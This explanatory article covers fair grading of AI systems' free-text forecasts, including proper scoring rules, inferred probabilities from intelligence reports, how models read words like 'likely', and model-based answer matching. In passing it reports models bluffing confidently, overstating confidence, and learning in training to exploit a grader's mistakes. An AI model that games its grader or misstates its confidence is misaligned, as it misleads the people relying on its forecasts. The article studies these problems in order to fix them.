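# Grading the free-text forecasts and judgments of AI systems fairly

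## What does it mean to grade a free-text forecast fairly?

A free-text forecast is a prediction in the forecaster's own words rather than one chosen from a fixed list of outcomes. Journalists, diplomats and intelligence analysts have long made such forecasts, and large language models, the AI systems that answer questions in prose, make them too. To grade a forecast, someone compares it with what later happened and gives it a numerical score. People use these scores to rank forecasters, train new models and decide whose advice to trust.

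AI and human forecasters now have such similar scores that the quality of the grading matters a good deal. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, rated the best models roughly level with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The forecasting firm Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human data in that comparison come from a single exercise in 2024. In a newer contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, could not distinguish from chance.

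Researchers often leave free text out of such comparisons. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tested forecasting agents on the live benchmark FutureX, but its main analysis covered only the multiple-choice questions, not the open-ended ones. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on short free-text forecasts but excluded long ones because they saw no clear way to grade them.

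### Four decisions behind one grade

Suppose that in January a model writes that the Belgian government will probably fall by summer and that a centrist coalition will replace it. On 24 June the prime minister offers the king the government's resignation. The ministers stay on as caretakers until October, when a new cabinet of two centrist parties and one nationalist party takes office. Part of the forecast came true. Grading it requires four decisions: what the model predicted and how confidently, what happened, how well the two match, and what score to give.

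Grading a forecast fairly starts with working out what it means. In a forecast that the government will probably fall by summer, the deadline could be 1 June, the solstice or, on a generous reading, the end of August. "Probably" has no agreed numerical value, and it might apply to the fall of the government alone or to the whole sentence. Misreading such words can have serious consequences. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) recounts that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean favourable odds. Anyone scoring the Joint Chiefs afterwards would have to choose between what they meant and what Kennedy understood, and that choice decides whether the failed invasion counts for or against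 them.

The outcome can be just as unclear. The decision about what happened is called the resolution. A cabinet that has resigned but still governs has fallen in the constitutional sense but hardly in the everyday one. Some outcomes may never become clear. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked an AI forecasting system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system answered 7%. One of its four written reasons was that the United States has no routine population-wide surveillance of colds, so nobody may be able to verify a halving. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question.

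Matching the claim to the outcome is often easy. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a forecast that names "the FBI" where the record has "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Exact string matching would mark this forecast wrong, but a model grader (a language model that grades answers) can handle such variants well. Chandak and colleagues used model graders for questions such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine in July 2025, and two different graders agreed on about 97% of the answers. The Belgian case is harder because two of the three parties in the new cabinet are centrist, and the grader must decide whether that makes the coalition centrist, which a list of synonyms can't resolve.

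The last decision is how to turn all this into a number. The grader may allow partial credit for forecasts that are neither fully wrong nor fully right, and the score also has to reflect the forecaster's confidence.

### Forecasts and judgments

Language models also give expert judgments that no later event will settle, such as answers to legal questions, diagnoses and mathematical proofs. The grader works from a reference answer, which is the answer recorded as correct, or from a rubric, a written list of criteria with points. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a rubric for maths, programming and essay answers that ran from 1 to 10, with 6 or 7 for a partly correct answer. The reference answer seems to matter more than the rubric. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had models grade answers to 24 open-ended exam questions and removed parts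 of the grading instructions to see the effect. Removing the criteria but keeping the reference answer made no measurable difference. Removing the reference answer as well lowered the reliability of the grades from 0.888 to 0.628, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, and inflated the scores.

A grade for a judgment can be little better than its reference answer, and reference answers can be incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people fact-check a sample of answers to trivia-style questions. They estimate that about 30% of the answers the dataset marks as incorrect are in fact correct.

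We usually learn eventually whether a forecast event happened, but one outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a probability. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* describes a journalist who declared a forecast wrong because it had given a law a 25% chance of being upheld in court and the court upheld it, even though events with a 25% chance happen one time in four. Only a long run of forecasts, all scored consistently, can show whether such probabilities are any good.

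### Scoring rules and honest probabilities

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. For a yes/no event, let *p* be the stated probability, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (*p* − *x*)². The logarithmic score is −log *p* if the event happens and −log(1 − *p*) if it does not, so it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what occurred. Lower is better for both. A forecast of 0.7 gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. With natural logarithms, its logarithmic score is 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. A forecaster who declares an event certain and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but an infinite logarithmic score. Both rules extend to questions with more than two outcomes.

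Depending on the earlier decisions, the Belgian forecast can get four different Brier scores for the same words and the same events. Suppose "probably" means 0.7. If the grader treats the sentence as one claim, the score is 0.09 if the claim is ruled true and 0.49 if it is ruled false because of the nationalist party. Another grader might find two claims, each at 0.7, with the first true and the second false, and average their scores to get 0.29. A third might multiply a 0.7 chance of a fall by a 0.7 chance that a centrist successor follows, which gives the pair a probability of 0.49. If that grader rules the pair false, the score is 0.24.

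The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed his score to deal with forecasters who were "playing the system". Brier (1950) observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than what the weather will be. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to play the system because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with first stating this idea clearly in 1956.

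The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. With probability *q* the event happens and the score is (1 − *p*)². Otherwise the score is *p*². The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster cannot change the term *q*(1 − *q*). The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so no other report is as good as the honest one.

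*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the chance of "yes" is 0.6. A forecaster who reports 0.6 expects a score of 0.24, and one who claims certainty expects 0.40. Counting correct guesses would not separate them, since both bet on "yes" and are right 60% of the time. Scoring by the plain distance between *p* and *x* would be worse. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) shows that forecasters could then always improve their expected score by moving the forecast to 0 or 1. In the same example, the forecaster who reports 0.6 would expect a worse score (0.48) than the one who claims certainty (0.40).

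Proper scores have some limits that matter for free text. Even an honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*) on an event with probability *q*, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance. A low average may just reflect easy questions, so comparing forecasters is safe only when they all answer the same ones. Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that no proper score of the usual averaging kind can give every constant, unskilled forecast the same expected score, so no single value of such a score indicates a lack of skill.

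Two proper rules can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose five events all happen. One forecaster gave each of them 50%, while another gave four of them 100% and the fifth 2%. The second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.19 against 0.25, but the worse logarithmic score, 0.78 against 0.69. The choice of rule also matters in training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five strictly proper rules as rewards for language models, and the resulting forecasters behaved differently.

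Calibration is a separate quality. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise at every other level. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained only half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more. But calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a smaller set of Brier's, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21, but the actual forecasts did better, at about 0.10. (Both scores are half of Brier's figures, which used a scale from 0 to 2.) Yang and colleagues compared prediction-market prices with five language models and found that the market had the second-best Brier score of the six but the worst calibration.

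### What fairness requires

A fair grading method must reward honesty. Proper scoring rules do this, but most tests of language models don't use them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that one gives little. When a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than an honest "I don't know", so a model that bluffs will outscore one that admits uncertainty.

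Forecasters should get no credit for vagueness either. In a master class for Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described pundits who seem to make bold predictions but specify no conditions, time frame or likelihood. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) complains that a forecaster who says something "may" happen could mean almost anything. Converting such words into probabilities solves only half of the problem, because in free text the forecaster also chooses what to make claims about. A model that honestly assigns 95% to "some tension within the Belgian coalition" can expect a Brier score of about 0.05, while one that honestly assigns 60% to a specific date and successor can expect 0.24. The less informative forecast gets the better score, even though the proper scoring rule is working as designed. A fair grader has to grade forecasters on the same questions or take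 account of how much each claim rules out.

Equal answers should get equal grades, whoever wrote them and in whatever style. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines this in terms of averages, so the expected grade should stay the same when a change to an answer leaves its facts and logic alone. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten model graders on sets of story ingredients that models had picked from a common pool, so that writing style could not reveal the source. Sets labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 on a seven-point scale, while the same sets averaged about 4.5 when labelled as another model's. Without labels, the graders showed no preference for their own work once the researchers had adjusted for the quality of the sets and excluded two graders that barely distinguished between them, so hiding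 the author's name is a simple precaution.

Graders will still make mistakes, but these should not favour one forecaster over another. An error can be lenient, crediting a wrong answer, or strict, rejecting a right one. The balance between the two can shift with little change in overall accuracy. In *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026), a model reading handwritten exam answers marked 52 right answers wrong and 1 wrong answer right. With a weak hint in the prompt, it marked 14 right answers wrong and 11 wrong answers right, while accuracy rose only from 97.6% to 98.4%.

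When a grader wrongly rejects correct answers, confident forecasters are penalized most. Suppose two forecasters give the same correct answer, one at 90% and the other at 50%, and the grader rejects it. The first forecaster's Brier score worsens from 0.01 to 0.81, while the second's stays at 0.25. Feng and colleagues saw this happen with 141 answers to factual questions. Exact matching against the reference answers rejected 42% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. Under those labels, recalculated confidence figures looked 0.239 Brier points better than the models' own stated confidence. Under human labels, they were 0.103 points worse. On a fresh set of questions, they were again worse under human labels, but only by 0.017 points, too little to rule out chance.

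Human graders also disagree with each other. The usual measure of agreement between two graders is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Two of Feng's annotators independently labelled 400 answers to factual questions that they could look up. Their kappa was 0.74, and a third person still had to settle 44 disagreements.

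## How is a forecast written in prose turned into claims that can be scored?

To score a forecast, a grader needs an event that either happens or does not, a deadline and a probability. Published forecasts seldom include all three. In 2006 the intelligence company Stratfor predicted that the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme "likely will result in Tehran eventually backing down". This forecast has no deadline or numerical probability, and it is unclear whether a negotiated settlement would count as backing down. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) developed a way to score such forecasts without first making them precise.

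### The inferred probability method

The researchers first list the future events that a document mentions, leaving out any that depend on another event. They keep the original wording, even when it is vague, and add a time period where the document gives none. Several readers then estimate the probability that the document implies for each event, setting aside their own beliefs, and the researchers average these estimates. Next, raters who have not seen the document find out what happened. They see each event as a statement in the past tense, so they can't tell whether the document predicted it or ruled it out. The researchers then score the averaged probabilities as if the forecaster had stated them.

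Unclear events can drop out of the scoring at two points. Readers may decline to give a probability, and raters may answer "I don't know", which Lehner and colleagues also meant for events too vague to judge. Raters could also say they were unsure but leaned toward yes or no, and the researchers counted that as a plain yes or no. One rater's verdict was enough if no other rater contradicted it.

The table shows six events from a declassified US intelligence estimate of 2007 on Iraq. The Brier scores follow from the readers' average probabilities.

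| Event, January 2007 to mid-2009 | Readers' probabilities | Raters' verdicts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab groups in Kirkuk violently resist Kurdish encroachment | 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 | yes, don't know | 0.01 |
| Outside actors are not a major driver of violence | 0.80, 0.85, none | no, don't know | 0.68 |
| Outside actors are not a major driver of stability | 0.80, 0.85, none | yes, don't know | 0.03 |
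| Syria shelters exiled Iraqi Baathists | 0.90, 0.95, 0.70 | yes, yes | 0.02 |
| Syria does too little to stop foreign jihadists | 0.90, 0.95, 0.70 | yes, yes | 0.02 |
| Turkey eliminates a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq | 0.70, 0.30, 0.50 | yes, no | none |

The estimate described Turkey only as "determined to eliminate" the safe haven, which may be why the readers' numbers differ so much. The raters also contradicted each other, so the event got no score.

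Lehner and colleagues applied the method to fourteen documents: nine from Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's and two US intelligence estimates. These yielded 237 events. Three people read all fourteen documents, and on the 201 events where all three gave a probability, their intraclass correlation was 0.70 (1 would mean identical probabilities). One reader still gave higher probabilities overall, averaging 0.71 compared with another's 0.62. When two raters both gave a definite answer on whether an event had happened, they agreed 79% of the time. Of the 237 events, 115 counted as true, 72 counted as false and 50 had no usable outcome.

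The documents were well calibrated, with observed frequencies about 0.11 away from the inferred probabilities on average, but their accuracy looked poor. The average distance between probability and outcome was 0.356, when saying 50% every time would give 0.5, and the events that did not happen had an average probability of 0.52. Lehner and colleagues attribute the contrast to what analysts choose to write about. Analysts skip the obvious and describe what will probably happen more than what probably won't, so 61% of the scored forecasts fell between 0.7 and 0.9. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives every event a 75% chance can expect a distance of 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.375, so we can learn little about the analysts' skill from the documents' 0.356.

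Hindsight might have biased the readings, since the readers worked on eleven of the documents years after the events. For three Stratfor documents, they inferred the probabilities at the start of the forecast period. Calibration was similar for these three, and the probabilities were better at separating events that happened from events that didn't than in the older Stratfor documents. Hindsight would have produced the opposite pattern. But the forecasts were different and covered different years, so the comparison is reassuring but doesn't rule out hindsight bias.

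The researchers also corrected for mistakes by the raters. If two equally accurate raters agree 79% of the time, each is right about 88% of the time, because 0.88² + 0.12² is about 0.79. The correction changed little. For the 51 events with an inferred probability of about 0.9, it raised the share judged true from 80% to 84%. The correction assumes that raters err independently, which is doubtful when both are interpreting the same vague sentence.

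### How the choice of claims changes the score

Graders can draw different lists of claims from the same text, each defensible, and get different scores. The five scored events in the table have a mean Brier score of 0.15. Two of them come from a single sentence, which denied that outside actors would be a major driver of violence or of stability. The two Syrian events also share a sentence. A grader who treats each sentence as one claim, with the same probabilities, has only three claims to score. The claim about outside actors then counts as false, and the mean rises to 0.24. A third grader might also count the opening of the sentence about outside actors, which states that Iraq's neighbours influence events in Iraq and are affected by them. Adding these to the original five as two more events, each at 95% and each true, lowers the mean to 0.11.

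Averaging the scores rewards this kind of padding, while adding them up would reward making fewer claims, since an extra claim can never improve a Brier total. Lehner and colleagues recommend using a common list of events to compare sources. If each text needs its own list, having the grader apply a written protocol before knowing the outcomes at least prevents anyone from picking claims to suit the result.

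*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a language model to split each answer into assertions and rate how decisively the answer states each one. The choice of prompt and model still determines how finely the model splits each answer.

Vague claims also distort the score. The 50 events without an outcome, about a fifth of the total, did not lower anyone's score. If a document's mistakes are all in claims that nobody can judge, it scores as well as a document without mistakes. A phrase such as "we cannot rule out" is compatible with every outcome. Lehner and colleagues also expect forecasters to misremember what they meant by vague words, recalling "fair chance" as a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it did not. Publishing the share of unjudgeable claims beside the score would at least make the vagueness visible.

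### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) drew 99 questions from 41 secret US intelligence reports and used the same questions to compare the reports with a prediction market. Members of the intelligence agencies traded on the market with points, and the price of a bet served as the probability.

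An invented passage illustrates how the questions were drafted. It expresses "moderate confidence" that a country will be more at risk of widespread internal violence in the next year, and adds that one group might confront another's militia. The market question was whether the two groups would have a lethal confrontation before 1 January 2014, with at least 100 deaths within one week and at least 10 on each side. Reviewers at the organisation behind the report could edit the wording. Of the 99 questions, 71 were precise like this one. The other 28 were deliberately fuzzy and kept phrases such as "seek to confront".

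A precise question is easier to resolve, but it no longer quite matches the report's forecast. For example, violence can spread across a country without 100 deaths in any single week. Five experienced analysts therefore gave their own probability for each event, then read the report and inferred the probability it implied. Of the 83 questions that at least two analysts answered, 22 had inferred probabilities that differed by 0.5 or more.

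The market's probabilities were on average 0.302 away from the outcome, closer than the inferred probabilities, which were 0.416 away. The gap was about as large on the precise questions (0.305 against 0.412) as on the fuzzy ones (0.300 against 0.427). Traders had fresher information than the reports' authors, but this explains little of the difference, since the market's lead was smaller when more time had passed since a report's publication, and the readers' error fell only to 0.394 when they could take recent events into account.

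Both sets of forecasts were too high. Judging from the calibration figures, only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so someone who gave every event 0% would have been about 0.18 away from the outcomes on average, closer than either group. (Average distance is not a proper score, but the market also beat the readers on Brier score.) Of 22 events that the readers put at around 50%, two happened. Turning broad predictions into narrow questions may have contributed to the overestimates, since a reader who carries "moderate confidence" over from a prediction of widespread violence to a question about a specific death toll will give too high a probability. This cannot fully explain them, because the traders, who could bet without reading the reports, also overestimated.

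Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the study had effectively compared the market with its five readers, analysts who were not trading on it, rather than with the reports. The readers had stated their own forecasts on the same scale just before inferring the reports' probabilities, and people are bad at setting aside what is already in their minds. Judges, for example, struggle to disregard inadmissible evidence. Mandel found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' own probabilities and those they inferred. Readers who forecast better also inferred better forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two mean Brier scores across the five readers. The readers' own first forecasts scored 0.194, close to the market's 0.188, while the inferred ones scored 0.252.

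Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied with an example of correlation without bias. Suppose someone forecasts Toronto's temperature for each month of the coming year, then copies out the forecasts on a weather site. The two lists will correlate strongly because summers are warmer than winters, even though the copying is unbiased. For a baseline, they correlated each reader's inferred probabilities with the *other* readers' opinions. This correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when the opinions were the reader's own. From the difference between the squares of these numbers, about 0.12, they estimated very roughly that bias accounts for 12% of the variance in the inferred probabilities.

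The researchers also rejected the idea that a report contains a true probability for readers to recover. An author who writes "fair chance" may have had no number in mind, so the study measured the reports as readers understood them.

The exchange established that analysts' opinions affected their readings, but the correlation of 0.52 does not show by how much. The estimate of 12% is probably too low because the baseline already includes some of the bias. If two analysts both think a coup is unlikely, and one lets that opinion affect her reading of a report, the probability she infers will also correlate with her colleague's opinion. It remains unclear whether the market was better than the analysts who wrote the reports. Even if reports should be scored as understood, the score depends on the readers as well as the report, and a report that one person reads as 20% and another as 70% has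 no single accuracy. Comparing several forecasters therefore requires the same readers for all of them, and those readers should not have to make their own forecasts first.

### What "likely" means to people and to models

Sherman Kent, a historian who helped found the CIA's Office of National Estimates, tried to give such words fixed meanings in the 1960s. In his scheme, which *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) reproduces, "probable" means 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" means 93%, give or take 6. Using agreed ranges like these loses very little accuracy. If a forecaster believes 87%, writes "probable" and is scored at 75%, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.12², or about 0.014.

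Most writers and readers have not agreed on what probability each word stands for. In the survey data in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022), the median for "likely" is 70%, with a spread of 11 points either way, and the median for "unlikely" is 20%, with a spread of 15. "Possible" is even less consistent, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which it stood for anything from 17% to 89%. People also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common.

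Language models interpret probability words much as people do, but assign somewhat higher numbers to most of them. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They rated the others higher than people do, with the largest gap at "possible" (about 51% against 37%). The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's final number was within 4.5 points of the original. Four small models were more than 25 points off, which is worse than answering 50 every time, so they are unfit to extract probabilities from prose.

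A modest difference in how a probability word is read can noticeably change a forecast's score. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) compared how people and older models read 17 expressions, and GPT-3.5 matched people better than the more capable GPT-4. Ballon reports in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough* that GPT-4 often put "likely" near four-fifths, where people put it near two-thirds. If an event forecast as "likely" doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.64 on GPT-4's reading and 0.44 on the human one.

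What a model has learned can also distort its estimate of what a speaker believes, much as Mandel suspected happens with human readers. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed ten models sentences in which a named person describes a statement with a word such as "likely" or "doubtful", and asked how probable *that person* thinks the statement is. When nobody could know whether the statement was true, seven of the ten models came closer to the typical human reading than individual people did. With trivia facts, the six best models gave probabilities averaging 7 points lower for the same expressions when the statement was false than when it was true. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference.

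These are 2024 models, but the risk for grading is clear. Suppose a model grader knows the outcome and reads "possible" as 75% if the event happened and 25% if it did not. The forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.06 either way, which is better than the 0.25 a rival would get for writing "50%". A simple precaution is to have the model infer the probability before it is told the outcome, though it may already know the outcomes of past events from training.

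*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead instructs the model to judge by wording alone, ignoring its own knowledge, and to give a score near 100 when a sentence contains no hedge. Human readers are more cautious. The estimate on Iraq stated flatly that Syria "continues to provide safe haven" for exiled Baathists, and Lehner's readers gave this an average probability of 0.85. If the claim had turned out to be false, the Brier score would have been 0.72 using their reading and 1 using a reading of 100%.

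Researchers have measured how closely models' readings of hedged language match people's. In *MetaFaith* (2025), scores from the best combination of model and prompt correlated at 0.665 with human ratings of hedging expressions. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports a mean squared error of 385 for a prompted GPT-5-mini, which is a typical error of roughly 20 points on a 100-point scale, and a much smaller error for a lightweight model trained for the task. Even a perfect reading may reveal little if the writer chose the words carelessly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that models hedge little and, in one study, claimed 94% confidence on average regardless of the quality of their explanations.

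### Asking the forecaster

Researchers can only infer what an old document meant, but they can question a language model directly. In one prompt, Yang and colleagues listed the possible outcomes and told the model to give each a probability between 0 and 1, add no other outcomes and write a three-sentence rationale. The questions still need careful wording. The question-writing instructions in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) distinguish "by" a month, which covers all the time until then, from "in" a month, which covers only that month. Mandel wanted a similar test for intelligence analysts, who would answer the market's questions themselves. They could give numbers or use the US intelligence community's seven official phrases, which researchers could convert to the midpoint of each phrase's range.

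Asking forecasters set questions keeps the reader's opinions out of the scoring and avoids most disputes over wording. But it tests how well forecasters answer someone else's questions, and a written forecast is valuable partly because the forecaster chose what to warn about. Lehner and colleagues point out that Tetlock's long research programme on political experts used set questions and never examined what the experts had published. Analysts also told Lehner and Stastny that they avoid numbers because readers mistake them for the results of a formal statistical analysis.

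It is probably best to ask language models for prose and numbers in the same answer. The grader can then score the stated probability and check whether the prose agrees with it. A model that writes "very likely" beside 55% will mislead its readers even if its Brier score is good.

### Forecasts given as ranges

Some forecasters prefer to give a range, such as a 50 to 70% chance of rain. A grader can score the midpoint, but then "50 to 70%" and "59 to 61%" earn the same score, so forecasters have no incentive to report the width honestly. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that a fixed formula can ensure an honest range always does at least as well as any other report only if it gives every forecast the same score.

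Suppose Ann believes that the chance of rain is exactly 60%, while Ben believes only that it lies between 50 and 70%. To keep Ann honest, a scoring rule must give her report an expected score at least as good as Ben's when the chance is 60%. To keep Ben honest, it must give his report an expected score at least as good as Ann's at every chance in his range, including 60%. So at 60% the two reports have the same expected score. By the same reasoning, Ben's report must match the best precise forecast at every chance from 50 to 70%. Under the Brier score, the best precise forecast has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance of rain, and this is a curve. But Ben's report earns one fixed score if it rains and another if it doesn't, so its expected score is a straight line in *q*. It therefore cannot match the curve across his whole range, and the rule cannot keep both forecasters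 honest.

Singh and colleagues avoid this problem with a lottery. After the forecaster reports a range of probabilities, the person using the forecast draws a random point within it, say a quarter of the way up, and acts on the probability at that point. The forecaster's reward depends on how well the action turns out. Because the forecaster knows the odds of the draw but not its result, shifting either end of the range would produce the wrong probability for some draws, so the honest range has the highest expected reward. The proof assumes that forecasters resolve their own doubts by the same draw, which is a demanding assumption for human analysts.

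## When does a free-text answer count as correct, and how is its confidence scored?

The easiest free-text forecasts to grade are short answers to set questions. For example, a forecaster asked who will be prime minister of Ukraine after a vote in July 2025 only has to give a name and a probability. The correct answer is Yulia Svyrydenko, but the grader must still decide which other wordings count as her name. The score should reward the forecaster both for picking the most likely candidate and for giving an honest probability.

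### Questions with one short answer

The Ukrainian question comes from OpenForesight, a set of about 52,000 training questions that Chandak and colleagues built. They used a language model to write three questions about each of 248,321 news articles. Each question came with background, an answer copied from the article, and criteria that specified the deadline, the source that would settle the question, and the form of the answer. The Ukrainian question required the full name as given in parliament's announcement.

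A second model threw out 60% of the questions, mostly because the article did not clearly settle the answer, and kept the best one from each article. More than 40% of the remaining questions contained their own answer. The second model rewrote these, and a text search removed any it had missed. The researchers also dropped questions with numerical answers, which left 7% of what the first model had written. To check these, they gave another model the source articles, and it answered 95% of the questions correctly, so most of them have a clear answer.

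News outlets sometimes report an event long after it happened, and a question about such an event is no longer a forecast. The researchers therefore had a model with web search look for the earliest date when anyone could have known the answer to each of the 302 test questions, and they also checked these questions by hand.

### Comparing the words

The simplest way to grade an answer is exact matching. A program ignores capitalization, punctuation and articles, and accepts the answer only if the remaining text is identical to the reference answer. Containment is looser and accepts any answer that includes the reference. Word overlap, or token F1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts, which gives a score between 0 and 1. The table applies all three methods to some possible answers about Ukraine.

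| Answer | Exact match | Containment | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yulia Svyrydenko | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Svyrydenko | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| I expect parliament to confirm Yulia Svyrydenko | 0 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Yulia Tymoshenko | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Anyone but Yulia Svyrydenko | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

Word overlap gives an answer naming the wrong Yulia a higher score than a correct answer written as a sentence, and it scores an answer that rules Svyrydenko out as highly as her surname alone. Exact matching accepts no wrong answers here but rejects two correct ones. Feng and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their pilot study, where containment cut the share of correct answers rejected from 42% to 17% but accepted 2 of the 26 wrong answers.

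Word overlap is even less useful for longer answers. A model can copy the phrasing of a regulation, for example, and still get the rule wrong. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked models real questions about South Korean fire-safety rules and compared their answers with the fire agency's official replies. One small model, given the relevant legal texts, scored 37 out of 100 on a measure of shared word sequences, and GPT-4o scored 26. But a model grader that checked the answers against the official replies for accuracy and completeness accepted 14% of the small model's answers and 59% of GPT-4o's.

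### Matching by a model that sees the reference

In answer matching, a language model receives the question, the reference answer and the forecaster's answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing, even if they are worded differently. The reference supplies the right answer, so this is usually easier than judging an answer without a reference.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference answer helps a model grade. They used difficult maths problems, for which a rule-based program could supply the correct grades. They then measured each model's agreement with those grades, correcting for chance much as kappa does. DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with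 the reference.

The researchers then compared model graders with human graders on two sets of exam-style questions. Recent matchers, which see the reference answer, agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Strong models that judged without the reference did worse, and more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

These results apply only to questions with a single right answer. The exam questions were originally multiple-choice, and the researchers discarded more than half because, without the options, they were too vague or had several good answers. Some forecasting questions have the same problem. Suppose the question is which company the US government will buy a stake in, and the government buys into two. If the reference answer names only one, a matcher will reject the other, though a grader with access to the news could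 easily confirm it.

The study also did not test the matcher on answers designed to fool it, such as vague answers or several answers at once. This matters most in training, where a model receives a reward each time the matcher accepts its answer and can learn to exploit the matcher's mistakes. For OpenForesight, Chandak and colleagues therefore used one matcher, Qwen3-4B, to reward the model during training and a different one, Llama-4-Scout, to test it. The second matcher is less likely to accept answers that exploit the first one's mistakes.

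Manual checks found the two matchers right at least 95% of the time. They agreed with each other about 97% of the time, though some of that agreement is expected by chance, especially when most answers are wrong, as they often are in forecasting. If both matchers accept a fifth of the answers, they would agree on 68% by chance alone, but 97% agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.91, which is very high. Agreement doesn't rule out shared errors, however, because two models can both accept the same vague answers.

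Matching becomes harder when the reference is a paragraph. In the fire-safety study, the model grader agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, which is about 15% of those the raters considered correct, and wrongly accepted 0.9%, which is about 3% of those they considered wrong. The two human raters agreed closely with each other (kappa of 0.88), so disputed cases explain little of the grader's strictness.

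### Answers that are too broad, too narrow or incomplete

An answer can be compatible with the reference without being equivalent to it. One question in the dataset that Feng and colleagues used asks where in Australia Dame Edna Everage, a comic character, comes from. The references give only Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne. A model grader that could only mark answers right or wrong rejected "Melbourne", which is less specific than the reference. Human annotators accepted it because the question doesn't ask for a suburb.

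Whether a less specific answer counts as correct depends on the question. "July" fully answers a question about the month of an event but not one about its date. The most reliable solution is for the question to state how detailed the answer must be, as OpenForesight does with its answer formats.

An answer that is more specific than the reference can agree with it and still be wrong. If the right answer is Melbourne but the reference is only "Victoria", the state that includes it, then "Geelong", another city in Victoria, is consistent with the reference but false. A matcher given only the reference can't detect the error. The fire-safety grader made the opposite mistake. When the official reply was short, it tended to penalise answers for extra detail, even when people judged them correct.

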